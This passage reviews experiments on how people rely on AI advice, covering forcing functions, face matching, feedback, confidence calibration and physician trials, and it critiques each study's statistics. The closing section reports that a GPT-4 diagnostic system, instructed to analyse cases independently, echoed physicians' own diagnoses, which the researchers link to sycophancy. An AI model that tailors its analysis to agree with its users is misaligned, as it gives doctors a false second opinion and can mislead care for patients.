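People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the simple displays. Preference, trust and difficulty did not differ significantly between the two. People preferred either kind of AI help to working without it.

Buçinca and colleagues base their claim of a trade-off between acceptance and effectiveness mainly on correlations. People who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. This doesn't establish that effective designs make people like or trust a system less, because people who notice its mistakes have more reason to distrust it than people who follow wrong advice without noticing.

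The researchers also measured need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They used a four-item questionnaire and split participants at the median. Among people high in need for cognition, preference fell significantly, from 3.75 with simple displays to 3.44 with forcing designs, and trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56. Among the rest, preference did not differ significantly (3.73 with simple displays and 3.86 with forcing designs), and trust was 3.93 with both.

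People high in need for cognition also gained the most from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues therefore warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between the two groups. Over all questions with AI help, the high group already found the carbohydrate source 67% of the time, against 44% for the others.

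The evidence for a widening gap is fairly weak. When the AI was wrong on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, forcing helped both groups by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. A gain that is significant in one group but not in the other does not show that the gains differ. Over all questions, forcing did not significantly improve accuracy in either group, so neither had a net advantage that could widen the gap.

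### Asking for advice about faces

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, as an officer does when checking a passport. A real face-recognition model gave the advice. It was right on 92.5% of the pairs, which raises the break-even ratio to about 12.3. The participants, who lived in Germany, knew that the AI could be wrong but not how often.

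In one experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs of photographs each. For half of the pairs, the AI's verdict appeared with the photographs. For the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, which they did 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

Results differed according to whether the AI was right. The odds ratios that Kokje and colleagues report imply roughly the following chances of a right answer for a typical participant and a typical pair of faces:

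| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice always shown | 96% | 69% |
| Advice on request, person asked | 97% | 62% |
| Advice on request, person did not ask | 94% | 81% |

People who did not look at the AI's verdict missed some of its correct answers but also avoided some of its wrong ones. People who asked for the verdict did better than with automatic advice when the AI was right, but no better when it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues' explanation is that people who request advice are usually unsure, so they have little judgment of their own to weigh against it.

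Across all pairs where advice was available on request, whether or not people asked for it, the estimates imply about 7 more right answers for every 100 wrong AI predictions and about 0.6 fewer for every 100 right ones. The ratio of gain to loss is about 11, slightly below the ratio needed for a net gain with an AI this accurate. This ratio is uncertain because the gain on wrong predictions was not statistically significant by itself, but it is consistent with the lack of any overall change.

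Another experiment, with 77 people, always showed the AI's verdict but made a similarity score optional for half of the face pairs. The score was the model's rating of how alike the two faces were, and a score above 60% counted as a match. People asked for the score on 12.0% of pairs when the verdict was right and 19.9% when it was wrong, which suggests they had some sense of when to doubt it. But the score did not improve overall accuracy. When people asked for the score, they agreed with the AI less often than when the score appeared automatically, and they rejected more correct advice.

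People thus asked for a verdict when they were undecided and for a score when they already doubted the verdict. A button that reveals advice can therefore make people more likely to follow it, but one that reveals supporting information may do little to overcome their doubt.

### Advice only when the person and the AI disagree

Kokje and colleagues' last experiment combined judging first with a filter. Eighty-six people judged some pairs without help and some with the AI's verdict beside the photographs. For the remaining pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them, after which they could change their answer. The published figures give the following accuracies:

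| | First answer, before any advice | Final answer, advice only on disagreement | Answer with advice always shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 89.4% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| AI wrong | 74.4% | 62.4% | 71.7% |
| All pairs | 88.3% | 93.2% | 92.3% |

Compared with advice that was always on the screen, judging first made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is the reverse of what forcing functions are supposed to do. Both differences were statistically significant, but the overall difference in accuracy was not. The 93.2% average was slightly above the AI's own 92.5%, but Kokje and colleagues describe the difference as marginal, and it is not firm evidence of complementary performance.

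Disagreements may have helped by showing people which pairs deserved another look. When the AI was right and people had started out wrong, they switched to its answer 59% of the time (relative AI reliance). When the AI was wrong and they had started out right, they kept their answer 84% of the time (relative self-reliance). The two figures add up to 143%, well above what random switching would give.

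The filter could not help when the participant and the AI made the same mistake. Participants knew that advice appeared only when the AI disagreed with them, so a pair without advice gave them no reason to think again. Similarly, the breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had flagged nothing.

Kokje and colleagues nevertheless report that overreliance on wrong advice fell from 2.12% of decisions with advice always shown to 0.9% with advice on disagreement. The comparison is misleading because the 0.9% includes only decisions in which people saw wrong advice and changed a right answer. It leaves out another 1.92% in which people made the AI's mistake before seeing any advice. The 2.12% includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, because the researchers could not identify them when advice was always shown. Counted the same way, the share of decisions that matched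 a wrong verdict was higher with advice on disagreement, at 2.82% compared with 2.12%.

The results for wrong AI verdicts come from few cases, because the AI erred on only 3 of every 40 pairs. Participants were not professional face-checkers. Kokje and colleagues recommend delayed advice for high-risk settings such as passport control and health care, where they think scepticism is more important, and advice at the outset where saving time matters more. But in their last experiment, people who judged first accepted more of the AI's mistakes, which is a reason for caution about delaying advice in high-risk settings. Trials with physicians who judged first offer more direct evidence about professionals.

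### Partial explanations

Software can also force people to think by leaving out part of the AI's reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network with links of different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

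Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the main problem were that people stop thinking when software does the reasoning for them, partial explanations should have worked better. A simpler reading is that full explanations made mistakes easier to find. Someone who can see the whole argument for a route through a network can add up the lengths and compare the total with that of another route.

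This fits the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which withholding part of a useful explanation adds effort where it doesn't help. As in the meal experiment, people high in need for cognition benefited more, this time from the explanations.

### Questioning an AI's plan

Judging first is hard when a chatbot drafts a report, because the user would have to write the report herself before seeing the draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead tested questions that people had to answer after they saw the AI's work. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans, and each error carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had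 irrelevant steps.

The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups:

- One group chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words.
- Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third group did both exercises.
- The control group clicked a button to proceed.

Participants then wrote feedback for the AI, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted error. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered it overlooked errors less often than people who answered the what-if question, and the difference was statistically significant. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the result doesn't establish that either question is better than a button.

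A second analysis makes even that conclusion uncertain. In the raw figures, people who considered assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and people who considered what-if questions gave the least accurate. The order was reversed in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and participants. In that model, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half the control group's. The paper nevertheless describes the two sets of results as consistent.

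One possible explanation is a coding mistake that made the model predict inaccurate rather than accurate feedback. Accuracy is also higher on tasks with planted errors in the model's estimates, but lower on those tasks in the raw figures. If the coding was reversed, the corrected model would suggest that the assumptions question beat the control. If it was not, the question may have made people worse at judging the plans. The published results are not enough to tell which is true.

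Interviews with 12 other people give some idea of how the questions worked. Some participants had concentrated on the draft and skipped the plan until a question prompted them to read it. Others reopened the source material, which they had barely looked at. When asked about assumptions, one participant found that the plan relied on information not supplied in the task. A forcing function should have these effects, but the interviews cannot show how often the questions led people to errors they would otherwise have missed.

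People rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either alone, but in the raw figures, those who did both gave no more accurate feedback than the assumptions group. Users' opinions of a forcing function may therefore be a poor guide to whether it helps them catch mistakes, as trust was in the meal experiment.

### Is interrupting people enough?

In a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica Hullman says she is disappointed when researchers propose forcing functions for one problem after another, from misinformation on social media to computer security and AI advice. She doubts how much can be learned from the approach. She argues that if making people stop is enough to fix their decisions, they were not really deciding before, and that talk of a "small nudge, big effect" can hide the different reasons people are thoughtless. She expects harder problems when people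 do reason deliberately but start from beliefs or intuitions that mislead them.

Hullman also sees a use for forcing functions as a baseline for judging more elaborate remedies, because their effect indicates how much of a problem comes from inattention. Without that baseline, researchers may credit an explanation or a chart with a gain that came from interrupting people. This is a real risk in research on AI advice, because most experiments on reliance have made people judge first, whichever remedy they were testing. Buçinca and colleagues raise a related concern about experiments that ask people to predict an AI's output. This task makes participants study the explanations, so the results may look better than they would if people were just making a decision.

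The best reply in the comments is that interruptions are "not always so easy". The commenter recalls driving to work for 45 minutes and realising in the car park that he had paid no attention to the journey. People spend much of their day like this, and advice to stop and think helps them little if they don't notice when they need it. Software can interrupt them at the right moment, which they can't reliably do for themselves. Another commenter adds that stopping may be a necessary first step towards a better decision but not enough on its own.

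The meal experiment gives both sides some support. Interrupting people more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice, but that share was still 22 percentage points lower than among people with no AI. Some of those who missed the right ingredient may have ignored the interruption, since a 30-second wait doesn't force anyone to think. Others probably thought about the meal but were still swayed by the AI's suggestion, and a longer pause might not help them.

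## Experiments on feedback

Feedback shows people whether they were right to follow the AI, which they may never learn from a confidence score or an enforced pause. In experiments, feedback has changed how much people rely on an adviser, sometimes after only a few cases. There is much less evidence that it helps them recognize wrong advice.

### What people can learn, and from how many cases

Researchers have tested feedback on three things:

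- Whether each decision was right. From enough of this outcome feedback, a person can learn which kinds of case the AI gets wrong.
- How accurate the AI has been overall. Someone else can work this out from hundreds of past cases, so the user needs none of her own. But one figure for all cases doesn't show her which answers to doubt.
- How well her own confidence matches her results. A doctor who finds that she is right only 70% of the time when she feels 90% sure has a reason to defer to an accurate AI more often.

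Learning from outcomes is slow. Suppose a user knows that an adviser is either 90% or 75% accurate and thinks both equally likely. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is 90% accurate by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.10/0.25, or 0.4, so one mistake cancels out about five right answers. Her best rule is to conclude that the adviser is 90% accurate if it errs on fewer than about one case in six.

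| Cases seen | Most mistakes she should accept from a 90% adviser | Chance of recognising a 90% adviser | Chance of recognising a 75% adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 59% | 76% |
| 10 | 1 | 74% | 76% |
| 20 | 3 | 87% | 77% |
| 50 | 8 | 94% | 91% |
| 65 | 10 | 94% | 96% |

After ten cases, she would still have about a one in four chance of misjudging whether the adviser is right 90% or 75% of the time. She would need about 65 cases to reduce that chance to 5%. To judge the adviser separately on five types of case, she would need about 65 of each type. Her own confidence is no easier to check. If she is right 70% of the time when she feels fairly sure, she could easily be right in 60% or 80% of 20 such cases.

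### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

People have good reason to lose some confidence in an AI when they see it err, because a mistake is stronger evidence than a right answer. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested in five studies with 2,367 participants whether people then turn to someone who errs more. In the first study, 361 people played a university admissions officer. They forecast the percentile rank of real business students among their classmates, using application data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Participants first saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, 15 of their own, both or neither, depending on their group. They then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's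 actual rank.

The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen its results were less confident in it and chose it less often than participants who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the human. This held whether the alternative was their own forecasts or another participant's. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Their example is a driver who forgives his own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS that makes the same error.

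Two features of the task may have made feedback especially damaging to participants' trust in the model. A forecast of someone's percentile is almost never exactly right, so participants saw an error in nearly every result, whereas a correct answer to a yes/no question shows no error at all. Participants also had to accept or reject the model for all ten students at once, while someone with an AI adviser can usually follow it on one case and overrule it on the next.

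Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, used a yes/no task and gave participants a summary of results instead of feedback on each case. In their first experiment, 1,994 workers on Mechanical Turk predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. For each case, they answered, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others got no figure, but everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 cases, a screen showed participants their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80%. They then judged 20 more cases.

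The stated accuracy affected how often people switched to the model's answer. This effect was smaller after they had seen the model's record, but it did not disappear. The remaining effect is reasonable, since a model that gets 16 of 20 cases right could have a true accuracy anywhere from under 60% to over 90%. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy hardly mattered after people saw a model get only 55% of cases right. An exploratory analysis suggested that people compared the model's record with their own. They tended to trust the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

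These people moved towards an adviser that had outperformed them, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants moved away from one. A summary gives mistakes as a percentage instead of showing the user each one, which may explain the difference. But the tasks and the measures of trust also differed.

### Judging an AI without feedback

People who never learn the right answers have to judge an AI in some other way. Lu and Yin reported in 2021 that they judge it by how often it agrees with them. In a yes/no task, if the person's accuracy is *h*, the AI's is *a* and their errors are independent, they agree at a rate of

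*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*).

A user who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 74% of cases and with a 75% accurate one on 65%. The 15-point difference in accuracy becomes a 9-point difference in agreement, so she would need about 280 cases to tell the two apart, rather than 65. A user who is only guessing will agree with both on half of the cases, so she can't use agreement to tell them apart. If the AI makes the same mistakes as the user, agreement will make it seem more accurate than it is.

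In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to a chatbot when its agreement with them doesn't indicate whether it is right. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For the first four, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In both conditions, it agreed with the student's original answer on two of the four. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student.

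In the third of their experiments, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues decided at random who would learn the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Anyone who came round to the chatbot's view therefore gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Among students who had a conversation with the chatbot, the following shares did so:

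| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was ten points more persuasive than one that had been right four times, though that difference could easily be chance. With feedback, students could tell the two chatbots apart after four questions.

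But feedback didn't help students recognise a wrong answer. Those who had learned that the chatbot was always right gave up a right answer more often than those who had no feedback, which was reasonable given what they knew. Students who saw a one-line recommendation instead of having a conversation gave way much less often, but the pattern with feedback was similar: 25% followed a source that had always been right and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. This suggests that students learned how far to trust a source rather than how to judge its arguments.

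Real advisers also differ much less in accuracy than one that is always right and one that is always wrong. In the first experiment, students got feedback throughout, and the fifth question was one they were unsure about. A chatbot with a perfect record persuaded 95% of them, one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and one that had been wrong every time persuaded 61%. The difference between 95% and 80% was not statistically significant, but students' confidence shifted significantly further towards the chatbot with the perfect record.

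Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments relied heavily on the chatbot from the beginning, and their reliance fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and to trust the chatbot only after it had performed well. In the last experiment, students followed chatbots more often than human advisers (83% against 65%), and a good record increased reliance on chatbots more than on people. These results are hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms, though chatbots, unlike Dietvorst and colleagues' statistical model, can explain their advice.

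### After a run of good advice

Officers who supervise electronic passport gates have to catch the occasional wrong verdict among mostly correct ones. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) simulated this job in three experiments, each with 30 students. The students judged whether each of 210 pairs of photographs showed the same person. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved".

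In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. The researchers told students to ignore the labels in the first experiment and to check them carefully in the second. In the third experiment, none of the labels on the first 140 pairs was wrong. For the first 70 of those pairs, students learned after each answer whether they had been correct. The last 70 pairs included wrong labels again, and students got no feedback on them.

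| Experiment | Loss of accuracy from a wrong label, same person | Loss of accuracy from a wrong label, different people |
|---|---|---|
| Students told to ignore labels | 9 points | 8 points |
| Students told to check labels | 18 points | 22 points |
| Early feedback and no early wrong labels | 25 points | 39 points |

The losses are differences in performance between pairs with wrong labels and pairs with right ones. Even students trying to ignore the labels did worse when the labels were wrong. Verdicts that appear to come from a human partner also sway people, according to research reviewed in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*.

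Fysh and Bindemann conclude that feedback made students rely on the labels more. The experiment can't isolate that effect, because the researchers introduced feedback and removed the early wrong labels at the same time. A long run of correct labels might have increased students' reliance by itself. Students could also have learned from the feedback that 65 of every 70 pairs showed the same person. Those who noticed this would tend to answer "same" whatever the label, and students in the third experiment did become worse overall at recognizing pairs that showed different people. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because they also accepted more wrong "different" labels.

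The 39-point loss is uncertain too. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in the last part of the experiment, so the accuracy figure for those pairs is based on 30 answers. When both kinds of wrongly labelled pairs are combined, students did significantly worse than those in the first experiment but not significantly worse than those in the second.

Still, the result fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people who learn of an adviser's perfect record are easier to mislead afterwards. If an AI is right 95% of the time, about half of its users will see no mistake in their first 14 cases. For these users, outcome feedback on those cases will only confirm that the advice is good, and they may stop checking before they have seen the AI fail.

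### Feedback on people's own confidence

Whether to follow an AI also depends on how likely the user is to be right without it, and people misjudge this as well. According to Koch, *Knowing About Knowing*, a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, found that those who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. The tendency of less skilled people to overrate themselves is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. The researchers tried to correct it with a tutorial that addressed people's view of their overall ability at the task.

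Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are You Really Sure?* that people need something more fine-grained, because they decide case by case whether to follow an AI. They ran three studies using the same kind of income-prediction task as Zhang and colleagues.

In the first study, 94 people judged 20 cases. For each case, they gave an answer and their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 cases. The researchers grouped each person's answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, someone who gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right has a gap of 20 points for that group. If they also give ten answers at 60% and get six right, the gap for that group is zero, and their average gap is 10 points.

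People with larger gaps between their confidence and their accuracy made more wrong final decisions, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Ma and colleagues call these errors underreliance and overreliance. But they counted every wrong final decision, including mistakes that people would have made without the AI. Someone who is overconfident and bad at predicting incomes will have a large gap and make many errors of both kinds, regardless of how they use the advice. The correlations therefore don't show that misjudged confidence causes poor reliance.

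The second study compared three ways of correcting people's confidence, with 241 participants and no AI:

- One group had to name features of the case that pointed to the other answer, and the most likely reason they might be wrong, before stating their confidence.
- Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer, with 200 coins worth a dollar.
- A third first worked through 20 extra cases with feedback. After each, they saw the right answer and whether their confidence had matched it, been too high or been too low. At the end, they saw their overall accuracy, their average confidence and a chart comparing the two at five levels of confidence.
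- A control group got no help.

All three methods made people's predictions more accurate than the control group's. Considering the opposite answer and getting feedback also brought confidence closer to accuracy, but betting did not. Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins were worth too little. The betting rules may also have contributed, because anyone who thinks she is more likely right than wrong makes the most money on average by betting all ten coins every time, so she gains nothing by working out whether she is 60% or 90% sure.

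People who had to consider the opposite answer found the task more complex and demanding, while those who got feedback or placed bets did not. The control group had the least appropriate confidence of any group, yet its members thought their confidence was more appropriate than the opposite-answer and feedback groups thought theirs was.

Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their third study because it worked without annoying people. They randomly assigned 117 participants either to the feedback session or to no calibration. Everyone then judged 20 cases with the AI, whose confidence they could see. People who had been through the feedback session:

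- had confidence that matched their accuracy better;
- were more likely, when they disagreed with the AI, to go with whichever of the two was more confident;
- made fewer wrong final decisions when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong;
- were more accurate both before and after they saw the AI's advice.

Much of the apparent reduction in underreliance may be the result of practice. The feedback group had seen the right answers to a batch of extra cases, and their unaided accuracy was 78%, above the AI's 75%. People who are better at the task will make fewer wrong final decisions even if they treat advice as before. Ma and colleagues also compared the groups' accuracy on just the cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed, which depends less on unaided skill, and found no significant difference. The feedback group's final accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy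 before seeing the advice, so there is no firm evidence that the AI helped them. A fairer comparison would have given the other group the same practice and right answers, but no feedback on confidence.

Going with the more confident party also led to errors when the AI's confidence was misleading. Of the AI's 20 answers, 13 were either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The other seven were misleading, mostly right answers with low confidence. The feedback group made fewer errors than the other group on the 13 answers but more on the seven misleading ones. Even a well-calibrated AI will give some misleading answers.

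The feedback had flaws that a designer could fix. Someone who reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time will still see "overconfident" after a fifth of those answers. The chart at the end avoids this by averaging, but 20 cases spread over five confidence levels leave about four per level, far too few to show whether 80% was the right figure.

Koch reviews an experiment in which confidence spread from an AI to its users. Feedback during the task reduced this effect on users' self-confidence but did not remove it.

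### Late, missing and one-sided outcomes

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and could reveal them at once. Jones and colleagues point out that such immediate feedback may be the exception in real use. It can take years to find out whether financial, dietary or career advice was right. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the chatbot's suggestions for the covering letter. Some questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a definite answer. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to spot mistakes.

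Practising on old cases with known answers, as Ma and colleagues' participants did, avoids the delay. But a user's knowledge of the AI goes out of date when its developer changes the model or when new cases differ from the old ones. Yin and colleagues give the same warning about stated accuracy, which is measured on data that may differ greatly from the cases the AI is used on.

Feedback can also be one-sided, because people often see only the result of the option they chose. Suppose an AI advises a loan officer on 100 applicants. It recommends approving 70, of whom 63 would repay, and refusing 30, of whom 12 would default. Its advice is right for 63 + 12 applicants, or 75%. If the officer follows all of it, she sees 63 of the 70 borrowers repay, so the AI appears to be right 90% of the time. She never learns that 18 of the 30 applicants she refused would have repaid.

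More cases won't correct her mistake. After 65 loans she will feel sure that she has a 90% adviser, and after 650 she will feel surer. Overruling some of the refusals would help only a little, because she would pick the applicants who looked safest to her and learn little about the rest. The bank could instead approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, but it would make some bad loans. A hospital has less freedom to order biopsies for patients whose scans the AI has cleared, so it may have to wait months or years to learn which cancers the AI and the doctor both missed.

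## Trials with physicians

In two trials, judging a case before seeing the AI's advice did not make doctors more accurate overall than seeing the advice at the start. One confidence display did raise doctors' scores, but half of the advice in that trial was wrong. Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities did no better on average than radiologists who didn't. Yet physicians should have more to gain from both remedies than most participants in the online experiments, because they know more about their cases.

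### Judging first when the AI breaks down

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judging first helps doctors cope with an AI that stops working properly. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 more experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with two pictures of each recording on screen. Half saw the AI's verdict just before the recording. The other half classified the sound and rated their confidence first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

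The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. But they had edited its verdicts so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the unaided answers that participants who judged first gave before seeing its advice. Those unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline.

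Judging first made no overall difference to accuracy. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they overruled it. Those who judged first did so on 52% of the sounds, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite result. In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people who judged first also accepted more of the AI's mistakes than people who saw its verdict with the photographs.

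The last block is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, but the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points for the gap in the last block. The researchers had also paired each sound in that block with pictures of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the mismatch or the AI's errors produced the result. Doctors who judged first encountered the mismatch before they saw any advice, which may have made them less sure of their answers when the AI disagreed.

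The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, so tiredness could have contributed. And a real system is unlikely to be wrong every time. On a yes/no question, a program that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right if users notice and reverse its answers.

The trial is better evidence against a large benefit. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice should help most when the AI is worse than the person, and the AI was worse for most of this trial.

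### Why so few doctors noticed

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three in each group, mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% reported a decline. Participants who judged first were no more likely to report one (33%, compared with 42% of the others), although they had seen each disagreement between their own answer and the AI's.

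The procedure included no outcome feedback, so disagreement was the main clue. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of the heart sounds unaided, and that she and the AI err independently. The number of sounds on which they agree would fall like this:

| Block | AI's accuracy | False alarms and missed abnormalities | Expected agreements in ten sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 and 0 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 and 1 | 5.6 |
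| 3 | 50% | 3 and 2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 and 5 | 2.0 |

If the AI really were 96% accurate, fewer than one in 5,000 blocks would have this doctor agreeing with it on two or fewer of ten sounds. By the end she would have strong evidence that something was wrong, but the fault could lie with either the AI or her own hearing.

The researchers' figure of 96% gave her reason to favour the second explanation. Someone who is right 80% of the time and disagrees with a 96% accurate adviser should expect the adviser to be right in six of every seven disagreements. Participants who deferred to the AI were therefore partly responding sensibly to a false accuracy figure. Their ratings fit this account. By the third block, those who judged first had become less confident in their unaided answers, though those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not fall clearly until the fourth block.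 Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors questioned their own judgment rather than the AI.

The result matters because hospitals and regulators often treat the doctor as the safeguard against a faulty system. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor shifts across many patients. Clinicians who used the Epic Sepsis Model could not do this. Unlike these participants, doctors in practice could examine the patient and look at other test results, but they would also be busier. A real decline in the system's performance might also be slower, and so harder to notice.

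### The AI as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of advice with a version of GPT-4 that could discuss a case, whereas the AI in Schlicker and colleagues' trial gave one-word advice. The 70 participants were American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, and 39 were still residents. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

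The researchers randomly assigned each small session of participants to one of two procedures:

- **AI as first opinion:** the physician pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before answering.
- **AI as second opinion:** the physician answered with conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted in the case with her answers, read the AI's analysis and chose whether to revise.

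The system had instructions to analyse the case independently, then combine its analysis with the physician's in a table that listed the candidate diagnoses, who had proposed each one, and the points for and against it.

| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both procedures beat conventional resources. However, the 75% for conventional resources is the average for the first answers of the physicians who then got a second opinion from the AI. Their gain of 6.8 points therefore includes whatever they would have gained from looking at the case again without an AI. The comparison for the first-opinion group doesn't have this problem, because those physicians were a different group from the one that produced the 75% and answered each case once.

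The 3-point difference between the two procedures was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 8 points. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps ("clinically actionable decisions"). Scores on the evidence for and against each diagnosis did not clearly differ. The result for actionable decisions is less certain than its *p*-value of 0.026 suggests, because it was one of several secondary comparisons and the test treated all 254 cases as separate observations, although each physician completed three or four on average. Cases from the same physician tend to have similar scores, so they provide less information than the same number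 of cases from different physicians.

If the difference is real, the AI's accuracy could explain it. The AI averaged 87%, well above the physicians' unaided 75%, so a procedure that made physicians give its advice more weight should have raised their scores. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar pattern in studies of older diagnostic software, where suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards.

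The second opinion still changed many decisions. Physicians' scores for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases after they read it and fell in 12. The number of perfect scores for these decisions rose from 61 to 88 of 146 cases. Everett and colleagues take the 12 declines as a reason to study harm as well as average benefit. The AI made mistakes. In one case it claimed that a patient had a fever, but a participant pointed out that the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F.

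The AI alone had the highest average score, although it was not significantly higher than the scores of physicians who used the AI. The trial therefore gives no evidence of complementary performance. Everett and colleagues report the AI's score as a mean of 87% in their results, a median of 89.5% in their discussion and 90% in their abstract. The 90% appears to be the rounded median, although it is presented beside the physicians' means. The AI's score is based on 30 answers. The AI suggested seven unranked next steps and the graders scored the first three, so it might have scored higher if it had been required to choose its best three.

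Physicians took an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 seconds when it gave a second opinion, a difference that was not statistically significant. Six physicians in the second-opinion group had not followed the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. Without those six, the second-opinion average rose to 723 seconds, and the 92-second difference became significant. That comparison is less trustworthy, because dropping people from only one group can undo the balance that random assignment created.

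### When the AI anchors on the doctor

Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's advice is meant to keep them from anchoring on it. In the second-opinion group of Everett and colleagues' trial, this seems to have made the AI anchor on the doctors' answers. The system was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the text it received already included them.

The researchers checked whether physicians' answers had influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 58 randomly chosen cases, half from each group. They compared the analysis with the first answers of physicians in the second-opinion group. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given those answers, and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of cases with access to the answers and 24% without it. Everett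 and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on people's ratings can encourage.

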